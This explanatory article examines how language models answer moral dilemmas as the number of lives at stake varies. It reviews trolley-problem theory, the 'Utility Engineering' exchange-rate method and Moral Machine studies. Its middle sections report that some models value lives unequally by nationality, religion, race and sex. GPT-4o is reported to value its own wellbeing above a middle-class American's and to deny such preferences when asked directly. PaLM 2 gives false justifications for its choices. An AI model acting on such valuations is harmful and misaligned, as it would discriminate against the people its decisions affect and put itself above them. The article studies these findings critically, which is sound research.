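# How language models choose in moral dilemmas when the stakes are varied

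## What varying the stakes can show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will usually answer a moral dilemma. In a stakes-scaling experiment, researchers hold the dilemma fixed and test whether the answer changes when they vary only the size of the stakes, most often the number of people an act would save. The results have five common interpretations: models trade lives at measurable rates, favour the greater number, follow moral rules until enough lives are at stake, respond to more lives being at stake but not to how many more, or choose inconsistently.

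In the simplest dilemma of this kind, an agent can kill one innocent person to save N others, and only N varies. An agent that kills at N = 5 may be counting lives, or it may follow a rule against killing that has an exception, say for cases where at least four lives depend on it. These two agents would choose differently at N = 2, where only the first would kill. Refusal at N = 5 is just as ambiguous. The agent may be unwilling to kill at any N, it may be willing to kill to save fifty people but not five, or it may count lives but treat a killing as ten times as bad as a death that nobody prevented. A single answer at one value of N doesn't show which kind of agent gave it, so the experimenter has to ask again with other values.

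### The trolley cases and the theories they divide

The number five comes from philosophy. Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where five men are working or steer onto one where a single man is working. In the second, rioters hold five hostages, and a judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. One man's death would save five in both cases, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled at the idea of the judge framing the innocent man. Foot's explanation was that our duty not to injure people is stronger than our duty to help them. The driver will injure someone on either track, so he should injure as few people as possible, whereas the judge would be injuring one man to help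 others.

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a passer-by who can throw a switch. If this bystander does nothing, he kills nobody and merely lets five die, so on Foot's account he should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought it was permissible for him to throw it. She then moved the agent to a footbridge over the track, where the only way to stop the trolley is to shove a very heavy man into its path. Everybody she asked said that this would be wrong. She explained the difference by arguing that the bystander makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, and that turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's rights, whereas shoving a man off a bridge does, even if he survives.

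Researchers who study language models use both cases, often under the names "lever" and "footbridge". *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models showed the same contrast between them that people do. Since a model has no bodily aversion to pushing anyone, the paper attributes the contrast to what the models learned about how human cultures describe the use of personal force, possibly reinforced by safety training. The models did not consistently favor outcomes or rules. However, the two cases vary the act and not the number of people at risk, so the contrast does not show what the same models would do with five hundred people on the track below the bridge.

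*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) notes that philosophers devised such dilemmas because the major theories of right action lead to different verdicts on them. Three of those theories matter here, and Larry Alexander and Michael Moore describe all three in *Deontological Ethics* (2007), their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

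Consequentialism judges a choice only by the state of affairs it brings about. If the deaths are the only consequences that matter, a consequentialist pushes the man off the footbridge, and would do so to save two people as readily as five. But a consequentialist who expects the killing to spread fear, or doubts that the man's body will stop the trolley, may refuse without holding any rule against killing. The theory also doesn't treat killing someone oneself as worse than letting others kill. Piers Rawling points out in *Deontology* that a consequentialist may have a duty to kill an innocent person if nothing else will prevent a larger number of such killings by others.

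According to deontology, whether an act is right depends on more than its outcome. In the absolute form of the theory, some acts are wrong however much good they would do, even when refusing to do them results in a catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry traces this position to Kant, who endorsed the saying that justice should be done even if the world perishes.

Many deontologists find that too much to accept and usually retreat to threshold deontology, the view that a moral rule holds until the consequences of following it become bad enough. In the entry's example, an agent may not torture one innocent person to save two others but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies somewhere between. Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), describes the threshold as a number of lives at risk above which consequentialist principles override deontological ones. In a simple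 version this number is the same for every rule, while in a sliding version it rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so that stepping on a snail takes far less to justify than stepping on a baby.

A standing objection to threshold deontology is that nobody can say where the threshold lies, or why it should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. Alexander adds that if the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it may be permissible to drag one more person into danger, because the rule against killing would then give way and the agent could save everybody by killing one. An experimenter can therefore look for a threshold near which one extra life changes the verdict, while thousands of extra lives make no difference far from it.

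### The response curve

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Researchers therefore study the probability that a model chooses the harmful act. The response curve is that probability as a function of N. To draw it, researchers ask the same question with different values of N, changing nothing else, and collect enough answers at each value to estimate the probability.

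Each of the five patterns produces a curve with a different shape. An agent with an absolute rule produces a flat line at zero, or near zero if it gives an occasional stray answer. A threshold deontologist's curve follows the same line at low values of N and then jumps.

In a free trade-off, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm, and every increase in the benefit counts. The curve rises gradually if the agent treats killing as an extra harm, beyond the life lost, and its answers vary from one occasion to the next. When the benefit barely matches the total harm, the answers are mixed, and as the benefit grows, a larger share of them favor killing. An agent that gave every life the same weight and never wavered would already kill at N = 2, and the curve would stay flat at one from there on.

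Scope insensitivity means responding little or not at all to the size of an outcome. When it is partial, the curve rises at first, because many lives seem to matter more than few, then levels off well below certainty even as N keeps growing. Inconsistency produces reversals, in which the model becomes less likely to kill as the number of people saved increases. These reversals violate monotonicity, the property that making an option better never makes it less likely to be chosen.

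The table gives an invented example of each, with the probability that a model chooses to kill one person to save N. The threshold in the second row is 1,000 lives.

| Pattern | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rule | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Threshold | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Free trade-off | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
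| Scope insensitivity | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Inconsistency | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

In the free trade-off row, every tenfold increase in N multiplies the odds of killing (the probability of killing divided by the probability of refusing) by about 2.2. The odds are 0.43 at N = 5 (0.30 divided by 0.70), 1.2 at N = 100 and 6.1 at N = 10,000. The probability levels off as it nears one, so its last step is small even though the agent still gives each tenfold increase in N the same weight. Later sections use the logarithm of these odds, the log-odds, because the row forms a straight line when the log-odds are plotted against the logarithm of N.

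Suppose a researcher tests only N = 5 and N = 100. The absolute rule and the threshold both give 0.02 at each value, so the researcher cannot tell a model that would never kill from one that would kill to save enough people. The free trade-off, scope insensitivity and inconsistency all give 0.30 and then 0.55. The researcher cannot tell these three apart either, and might well report from the rise that the model weighs lives. Adding N = 10,000 separates all five patterns, because the absolute rule then gives 0.02, the threshold 0.97, the free trade-off 0.86, scope insensitivity 0.56 and inconsistency 0.21.

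One extra value is so informative partly because of how the example is built. If the threshold lay at ten million lives, the first two rows would be identical across the table. No finite test can rule out a threshold above its largest N. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that philosophers usually set thresholds so high that the theory's verdicts resemble those of an absolute rule. An experiment that stops at a hundred lives will therefore tend to make threshold deontologists look like absolutists.

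The spacing of the values of N matters too. A model's switch point is the level of stakes at which it goes from mostly refusing an act to mostly choosing it. The threshold row was built with a switch point of 1,000, but from the table alone, a reader could tell only that it lies between 100 and 10,000. A switch point also doesn't establish a threshold, since the free trade-off row has one too, at about 56 lives, where its formula passes one half. The two rows differ in how abruptly the curve climbs around the switch point, and this shows only if the values of N are close together there. Even then, an agent that places a large fixed weight on not breaking the rule can produce a curve very close to a threshold curve.

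A model might choose to kill in 2 answers out of 100 at every N, either because it follows a rule against killing or because the number doesn't affect its answers in any setting. A case described by Foot can help distinguish these explanations. One patient needs the whole supply of a scarce drug, and five others could each survive on a fifth of it, so the choice is between helping one and helping more, without injuring anyone. If a model gives the drug to the larger group but refuses to push the man off the bridge for any N, its flat line reflects an objection to the act rather than insensitivity to numbers. At the other extreme, if a model already chooses to kill in 99 answers out of 100 at N = 2, that rate can hardly rise. The experimenter then has to make the act worse, for instance by having it kill ten people, before a larger N can make a visible difference.

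### From answers to a probability

Researchers put the question in three main ways. In a forced choice, the model is given only two answers, such as "A: push the man" and "B: do not push him", with no option to call them equal or to decline. On a rating scale, the model gives a number, for example from 1 ("never acceptable") to 7 ("clearly right"). In an open answer, the model responds in its own words, and a person or a second model then records which choice it made.

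In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), models gave both a decision and written reasoning, with the reasoning first in one condition and the decision first in another. The researchers then used a separate prompt to sort the reasoning into labelled rationales. When a reply contained no valid decision, they asked again. Many of the models had answered every dilemma after one or two attempts, but a few needed many more. Many apparent refusals were replies in the wrong format.

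With a forced choice, a researcher can estimate the probability of each answer by counting. The researcher asks the model the identical question a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation, and if 55 of the answers are "push", the estimate for that value of N is 0.55. If the developer gives access to the model's internal probabilities, the researcher can read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" without repeating the question. With ratings, the researcher must choose between plotting the average rating against N, which gives a curve in scale points, and counting the share of ratings above the midpoint, which gives a probability. Someone has to sort open answers before counting them.

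The calculated probability of a choice depends on how refusals are counted. Suppose that a model chooses to push in 60 out of 100 answers, chooses not to in 20 and declines to decide in 20. The probability of pushing is 0.75 (60 out of 80) if the researcher drops the refusals, and 0.60 if the researcher keeps them in the total. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* instead treated refusals by a model from the French company Mistral as a third type of response, alongside acting and not acting.

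The number of repetitions limits how much of a curve's shape one can trust. If the true probability is 0.55, an estimate from a hundred answers has a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of about 0.05. The gap at N = 10,000 between the free trade-off (0.86) and scope insensitivity (0.56) is far larger than that. But a fall from 0.55 to 0.50 between two neighbouring values of N could easily be due to chance, and a researcher would need well over a thousand answers at each value before calling it a reversal.

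## The case that models trade lives at measurable rates

The case for measurable rates rests mainly on *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. The team had 23 language models choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes, and argued that the more capable models rank outcomes on a single scale of value. Researchers can use such a scale to calculate an exchange rate, the number of lives in one group that a model treats as equal to one life in another. The paper's best-known rate, for OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), is about ten lives in the United States for one life in Japan.

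### Coherent preferences

An exchange rate makes sense only if a model's choices are coherent, which in decision theory means that its preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If both conditions hold, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Mazeika and colleagues point out, in the version of their paper for the NeurIPS machine learning conference, that utility in this sense has no special tie to utilitarianism. For example, someone who ranked outcomes only by how many kayaks he would own would also have a utility function.

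The main test used 500 one-sentence outcomes, such as the model receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers presented two outcomes at a time as observations about the state of the world, asked the model which implied state it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair twenty times, ten with each outcome listed first. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of the probability that the model picks a given outcome, but the researchers found that asking more often barely changed the results. Averaging over the two orders cancels any habit of picking the option listed first, though the researchers and their critics disagree about what such a habit means.

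To test transitivity, the researchers drew random triples of outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. They reported a share of cycles below 1% for the largest models. Their figures for GPT-4o imply about 2.5%, compared with about 33% for a simulated respondent that picked "A" or "B" at random. GPT-4o was also decisive. On average, 90% of its answers about a pair favored the same outcome, regardless of which was listed first, compared with 59% for the random respondent.

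Both measures improved with capability, as measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. Across the models, MMLU score had a correlation of 0.87 with decisiveness and −0.79 with the logged frequency of cycles. This trend is a large part of the argument, because if the preferences came from sloppy answering, one would expect better models to show less of them.

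### From choices to utilities

No model was perfectly consistent, so the researchers needed a way of estimating utilities from noisy answers. They used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, which has a mean μ and a variance σ². Each time the question comes up, the agent in effect draws a utility for each outcome and picks the higher one. The probability of preferring x to y is then

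P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the two means are equal, the probability is 0.5. If they are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the probability is 0.84. At two units apart it is 0.98.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers asked each model about 8,965 of them and collected about 179,000 answers per model. They used these answers to fit 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. After each round of questions, they refitted the utilities and mostly chose the next pairs from outcomes that had nearly equal utilities and few comparisons so far, because answers about those pairs would be the most informative.

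They then tested the fit on randomly chosen pairs that they had kept out of it. GPT-4o preferred the outcome with the higher fitted utility in 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for the random respondent. Accuracy also rose with capability (its correlation with MMLU scores was 0.76).

The 92% is informative because each outcome gets one mean and one variance, regardless of what it is paired with. A model could be decisive about every pair and still score poorly if, for instance, it compared a kayak with a coffee mug by price but with a horse by usefulness, because no single ranking would then predict its choices. A high score on new pairs means that one ranking predicts most of the model's choices.

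Mazeika and colleagues offer further evidence that the utilities are more than a convenient summary:

- They trained simple linear formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it read the description. For a Llama model with one billion parameters the predictions were near chance, but for one with 70 billion they were almost as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices.
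- They asked about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In more capable models, the utility of the gamble came closer to the average of the utilities of its possible results, which is how an agent that maximises expected utility would value it.
- They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

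GPT-4o's utilities also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors or relabelled the options.

### The exchange rate

For exchange rates, the outcomes take the form "N units of X". X might be people from Japan whom a treatment saves from a terminal illness, with N set to 1, 10, 100 and so on. Each combination of a group and a number is a separate outcome and gets its own utility from the Thurstonian fit. The researchers then draw a curve through the utilities for each group:

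U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(1) is zero, the intercept b_X is the utility of a single unit. The slope a_X sets how quickly utility rises with N. Every tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 times a_X, so going from 100 lives to 1,000 adds as much as going from 1 to 10. Utility always rises with the number of lives, but each additional life adds less than the one before. An agent that maximised expected utility on this curve would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and a coin flip between saving one person and saving a hundred.

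According to the paper, this curve often fits very well. In the plot illustrating this, GPT-4o's utilities for the wellbeing of named individuals lie close to the fitted lines. The researchers left out any person or group whose average squared error exceeded 0.05.

The exchange rate follows by asking when two curves reach the same height. Setting the utility of N_X units of X equal to that of N_Y units of Y and solving gives

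N_Y = e^((b_X − b_Y) / a_Y) × N_X^(a_X / a_Y)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent on N_X is 1 and the first factor is the exchange rate, which is the same at every quantity. With both slopes at 1 and intercepts 2.3 apart, the rate is e^2.3, or about 10. If the slopes differ, the rate changes with the quantity. With a slope of 1 for X, a slope of 0.8 for Y and equal intercepts, N_Y is N_X raised to the power 1.25.

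| Units of X | Matching units of Y, slopes 1 and 1, intercepts 2.3 apart | Matching units of Y, slopes 1 and 0.8, equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 320 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,600 |

In the right-hand column, one unit of X is worth one of Y, but a thousand units of X are worth 5,600 of Y. The exchange rate between X and Y is therefore 1, 1.8, 3.2 or 5.6, depending on the quantity. Mazeika and colleagues still report one number for each pair, calculated "by combining forward and backward comparisons". They describe this step only briefly and do not list the slopes for each country, so readers cannot tell how steady the published rates remain as the numbers grow.

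The published chart for GPT-4o ranks eleven countries by the value the model places on a life there, from highest to lowest: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the ten-to-one rate between the United States and Japan is given in the paper's text; the others appear as bars on a logarithmic scale. In a similar chart for religions, GPT-4o traded about ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, and they argue that only the pattern across many choices reveals these rates.

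If a rate of ten to one holds at all quantities, GPT-4o should prefer saving one person from Japan to saving one from the United States, have no preference between one from Japan and ten from the United States, and prefer saving a hundred from the United States to saving one from Japan. This is a free trade-off in the sense defined earlier, because nationality changes how much weight a life gets but every group's lives still have some weight.

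### Newer models

In October 2025, a blogger who writes as Arctotherium reran the experiment with the team's published code and reported the results in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*. The post covered ten models that were then current: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, three sizes of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 Fast. It added race, sex and immigration status to the experiment's comparisons of countries and religions. Nobody has peer-reviewed this work, and Arctotherium paid for it privately and could not afford to test every model on every category. All the models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, because reasoning would have cost about a hundred times as much.

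Other models only partly shared GPT-4o's ranking of countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a broadly similar order, with Nigerians at the top and Americans and Europeans well below. Gemini 2.5 Flash also ranked Nigerians highest, but valued them only 33% above the French, whom it ranked lowest. GPT-5 valued lives almost equally across countries, even though it comes from the same company as GPT-4o. The comparison with GPT-5 is imperfect because Arctotherium asked it about deaths and most of the other models about people saved from terminal illness.

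Results for race and sex were more uniform. Nearly all the models valued white lives below those of other groups, often by a large factor. GPT-5 valued the other groups roughly equally and white people about a twentieth as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. Most models also preferred saving women to saving men, at rates between about 1.5 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 to 1 for GPT-5 Nano.

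Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the exception, valuing lives nearly equally across both race and sex. The contrast was sharpest for immigration status. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued an undocumented immigrant about 7,000 times as highly as an agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, while Grok 4 Fast valued the immigrant only 30% more highly. Arctotherium believes that xAI deliberately trained for this result, mainly on the grounds that it matches Musk's stated views, but has no direct evidence and allows that Grok's training data might explain it. Grok 4 Fast still favored some individuals over others, valuing a year of healthy life for the footballer Lionel Messi about 10,000 times as highly as one for Vladimir Putin.

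On one reading, these results strengthen the original case, because other models also yield rates, the method can find near-equality where it exists, and models from different companies share some of the same biases. But the rates also depend on the measure. When Arctotherium counted years of healthy life gained instead of people cured, Gemini 2.5 Flash valued white people about half as much as others, a far smaller gap than before. When the measure was deaths, the model ranked Middle Eastern people below white people, although many of its answers in that run were invalid. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first among the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second to last, though both terms refer to largely the same people.

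Some of the underlying numbers show how far a rate can be from any single choice. Arctotherium prints part of the fitted utilities for GPT-5 Nano, the smallest and least coherent of the GPT-5 models. The death of one person from the United States has a mean utility of −0.026 and a variance of 0.30, and the death of one person from Pakistan has a mean of −0.049 and a variance of 0.57. Put into the Thurstonian formula, these values predict that the model would pick the American death over the Pakistani one in about 51% of answers, which is practically a coin toss. Yet the exchange rate from the same run makes a Pakistani life worth almost fifty American ones. The run also makes a Pakistani life worth twenty Indian ones, while at a single death the fitted means lean very slightly towards the Indian life. Such rates depend on how the curves behave across larger numbers, and where a curve is nearly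 flat, a tiny gap in utility becomes a huge gap in lives. (The same figures imply that GPT-5 Nano would choose receiving one dollar over one American death only about 70% of the time.)

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applied a related method to newer models. It displays results for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the organisation also evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For pairs of prominent people, the dashboard asks a model which one it would rather work for and support, whose growing influence it would welcome, which it trusts to do the right thing, and which it cares about more. For companies it asks about support, influence and trust, and for countries only about influence and trust. None of these questions measures how a model values lives. A country can rank high because a model says it would welcome the country's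 growing influence or trusts it to be a force for good, even if the model values the country's inhabitants no more than other people.

The dashboard's scores also measure something different from exchange rates. The Center for AI Safety fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each person, company or country a strength such that the log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's strength minus B's. It then converted the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so the model picks the higher-ranked name in about ten out of eleven answers. An exchange rate of ten to one would mean that the model is indifferent between one of A and ten of B. The dashboard's questions contain no quantities, so their answers can't be used to calculate such a rate, even though the downloadable files of Elo scores are named "exchange_rates". Each model also answered each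 question only once in each order, after giving a brief reason, and the analysis dropped refusals.

### Summarising choices and sacrificing people

The caption to the chart of countries describes GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The experiments support the claim that GPT-4o's answers about which state of the world it prefers can be summarised by a set of utilities in which ten American lives equal one Japanese life. They do not show that the model would let ten Americans die, or kill them, to save one person in Japan.

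Even as a summary, the rate has less support than the 92% accuracy suggests. That figure comes from the 500 mixed outcomes, where many pairs are easy, such as a new kayak against an asteroid impact, which almost any ranking would get right. The choice between nine Americans and one Japanese person is much closer, and the paper gives no separate accuracy for questions about lives. It also doesn't report how often GPT-4o chose each side when the choice was between ten people from the United States and one from Japan. The rate predicts an even split in that case, so the result would be the most direct check on it.

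Coherent preferences do not by themselves imply a willingness to trade. Suppose an agent ranks every outcome in which it kills nobody above every outcome in which it kills somebody, and within each group prefers fewer deaths. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and a researcher could fit utilities to 500 outcomes and predict its choices on new pairs almost without error. Yet the agent would never choose to kill, however many lives that would save. The claim of a free trade-off therefore depends on the logarithmic curve. Because the curve rises without limit, saving enough people always outweighs any fixed harm. The choices support the curve over the range of N, the number of people saved, that the researchers tested, but beyond that range it is an assumption. Whether models reliably prefer saving more lives to saving fewer is a separate question, which requires a test of monotonicity.

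In these questions, two groups are in danger and the model picks which rescue it would rather learn had happened. It is never asked to harm anyone, so the situation resembles Foot's case of the scarce drug more than the footbridge case. A model could value one group's lives at ten times the other's in this comparison and still refuse to push one person off a bridge to save any number of others.

The evidence that utilities guide behaviour is also limited. A model that names the painting it values most is only answering a question, and even the largest models named an option other than the one with the highest fitted utility in a sizeable share of cases. The paper does not show a model allocating medicine or dispatching rescuers at the rates on the chart. That behaviour would matter most in practice, and the rates suggest what to look for. A system that triaged patients by GPT-4o's fitted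 utilities would treat one person from Japan ahead of several Americans.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. Each outcome describes a change from a starting point that the prompt leaves unstated, so two models may be evaluating different changes. For example, a model that assumed cancer was already curable would place little value on a cure. They also concede that absolute prohibitions fit poorly into their framework, because a utility function can represent them only by assigning infinite values. They conclude that utilities are "necessary but not sufficient for a complete account of value".

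## The case that models favour the greater number

Calculating an exchange rate between lives means assuming that a model would rather save more people than fewer. Researchers have tested this assumption most often with the Moral Machine, originally a website experiment for people, which several teams have rewritten as text for language models. Most of the larger models in these tests save the larger group, many of them more reliably than people do, but some small models tend to save the smaller group.

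### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to their website what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. The car kills one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and visitors had to pick one of the two outcomes (a forced choice). The site collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

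A program composed each crash from a set of twenty characters, including a boy, a girl, doctors, executives, a criminal, a dog and a cat. It varied nine factors. Six described who was in the groups: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was inside the car or on the crossing, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had thirteen crashes, two for each of the first six factors and one that the program filled at random.

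Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that, in crashes that test number, the program puts the same one to four characters on both sides and then adds one to four more to one side, up to a maximum of five on that side. For example, a woman and a boy might face a woman, a boy and an executive. Someone who spares the smaller group can't be doing so because it contains a child, since the larger group contains one too. But the extra characters can be anyone in the cast, so sometimes the only addition is a criminal or a cat.

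### Measuring the effect of number

Awad and colleagues separated the nine factors by calculating an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each, which is how much that factor changes the probability of being spared, averaged over all the other factors. If visitors spare the larger group in 80% of the crashes that test number and the smaller group in the other 20%, the AMCE of number is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, or 60 percentage points.

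The 80% in this example is an average. Visitors might spare the larger group 90% of the time when the car only has to stay on course, and 70% of the time when it has to swerve. The program randomly picks which group is in the car's path, so each group is there about half the time, and the car's path gives neither an advantage overall.

Since one group always dies and the other always lives, the two probabilities add up to one. If p is the probability that a respondent spares the larger group, then

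AMCE = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

An effect of 1 means the respondent always spares the larger group, 0 means the respondent spares each group half the time, and a negative effect means the respondent usually spares the smaller group.

The strongest of the nine human preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect of age was 0.49, so visitors spared the younger group about three times out of four. The effect of number was slightly larger. The preference for letting the car stay on course was only 0.06, a split of 53 to 47.

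An average effect doesn't show how the response changes as the difference in group size grows, so Awad and colleagues also plotted the effect separately for one, two, three and four extra characters. The table shows three invented respondents, each with an average effect of 0.60.

| Response to number | 1 extra | 2 extra | 3 extra | 4 extra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
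| Levelling | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Flat | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first respondent gives weight to every additional life. The second distinguishes one extra life from several but not two from four, and the third responds only to which group is larger. The average in the last column assumes that the program first picks the size of the shared group and then the number of extra characters, and that every permitted value is equally likely. About 52% of the crashes would then have one extra character, 27% two, 15% three and 6% four, so the average mostly reflects small differences. In the human data, the effect grew with the number of extra characters, and the effect for two matched the mean.

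Even a row that rises with the number of extra characters is ambiguous, because that number also affects the ratio between the groups. Four extra characters always means one against five. One extra character can mean one against two, but on the same assumption nearly half of these crashes set four against five, where the larger group is only a quarter bigger. A respondent who cared about ratios would therefore also produce a rising row. Comparing one against two with four against five would separate the effect of the ratio from that of the difference, since the difference is one life in both.

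### What the models chose

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) turned the crashes into written descriptions and asked each model whether "Case 1" or "Case 2" was better. GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 received 50,000 scenarios each, and GPT-4 received 10,000 because of its cost. Saving more lives was the strongest of the nine preferences for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and the second strongest for GPT-4, after saving people over pets.

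PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked it to explain choices that sacrificed the larger group, its explanation was often that fewer people would die, which was false. The same explanation appeared in scenarios about physical fitness, where both groups were the same size. PaLM 2 may have learned that fewer deaths are a good justification but failed to compare the groups correctly. That fits its explanations better than a preference for smaller groups does.

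A much larger comparison by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) covered 52 models, with 5,000 to 50,000 scenarios each. The table gives some of their results, with the last column calculated from the formula above.

| Respondent | Effect of number | Larger group spared |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | about 1.0 | nearly always |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | above 0.9 | over 95% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.7 | 85% |
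| Gemini models (Google) | 0.4 to 0.8 | 70% to 90% |
| People | 0.6 or 0.7 | 80% or 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | −0.3 | 35% |
| Small Gemma 2 (Google) | −0.4 | 30% |

The entry for people has two values because bin Ahmad and Takemoto give 0.6 in some places and 0.7 in others. Both are higher than the average effect in the original human data. The two values probably refer to crashes with four extra characters, as the human marker in Takemoto's 2023 charts did. GPT-4o's preference for the larger group would also look stronger than people's if it were compared with the human average.

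Takemoto suggested in 2023 that models make more uncompromising decisions than people, perhaps because training rewards confident predictions. But the human figure pools the answers of millions of people who disagree. If three quarters of them always saved the larger group and the rest always saved the smaller one, the pooled effect would be 0.5, although nobody had a moderate preference. A single model with an effect of 0.9 may therefore be no more extreme than many of the people in the human average.

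An effect close to 1 has almost no room to rise, so it also hides how the response changes as the difference in group size grows. o1-mini's results are equally consistent with valuing each additional life and with picking the larger group regardless of how much larger it is.

The preference also appears in other languages. For *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) wrote 460 short crash dilemmas, translated them into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models, listing the two groups in both orders. In the dilemmas about number, both groups contained the same type of character, so they differed only in size. To avoid refusals, the researchers began the model's answer with a sentence that broke off after "it should save". Instead of an AMCE, they report the share of choices in which the model saved more lives, so a share of 80% corresponds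 to an AMCE of 0.60.

Few of the 19 models matched human preferences closely, but their preferences about the number of lives were not the main reason. A model's overall distance from human preferences correlated at 0.87 with its preference about gender, 0.69 with age and 0.68 with fitness, but at no more than 0.45 with any of the other three, including number. GPT-4o Mini was among the worst matches because its preferences were nearly all-or-nothing on questions that divided people. Jin and colleagues also noticed that models readily answered questions about species or the number of lives but tended to avoid questions about gender.

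The wording of a question can affect all of these figures. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) examined how well models' moral judgements hold up when the prompt changes. According to the Royal Society's announcement of the results, *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, even labelling the options "(A)" instead of "Case 1" can strongly influence the answers. This matters most for small and middling effects, because a habit of picking one label could explain little of an effect of 0.9 but might explain much of one of −0.3.

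### Model size and agreement with people

The models at the bottom of the table are small, so size may explain the difference. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most received 10,000 scenarios. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, received 5,000 because they take longer.

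For each model, Takemoto calculated the nine AMCEs and measured how far they lay from the human ones:

D = √( (m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)² )

Here m₁ to m₉ are the model's effects and h₁ to h₉ the human effects. Distance fell roughly in proportion to S^(−0.10), where S is model size, so a model ten times larger has an expected distance about 21% lower (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79). Over the whole range of sizes, the fitted curve falls by a little more than half. Size accounted for about half of the variation in distance, with both on logarithmic scales. Small models differed from one another much more than large ones.

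Reasoning models were closer to people than other models of the same size, mainly when they were small. Takemoto's fitted coefficients imply that their distance from people was about 30% shorter at one billion parameters and about 9% shorter at 100 billion. Release date made no detectable difference once he accounted for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. For closed models such as GPT and Claude, he had to use published estimates of size.

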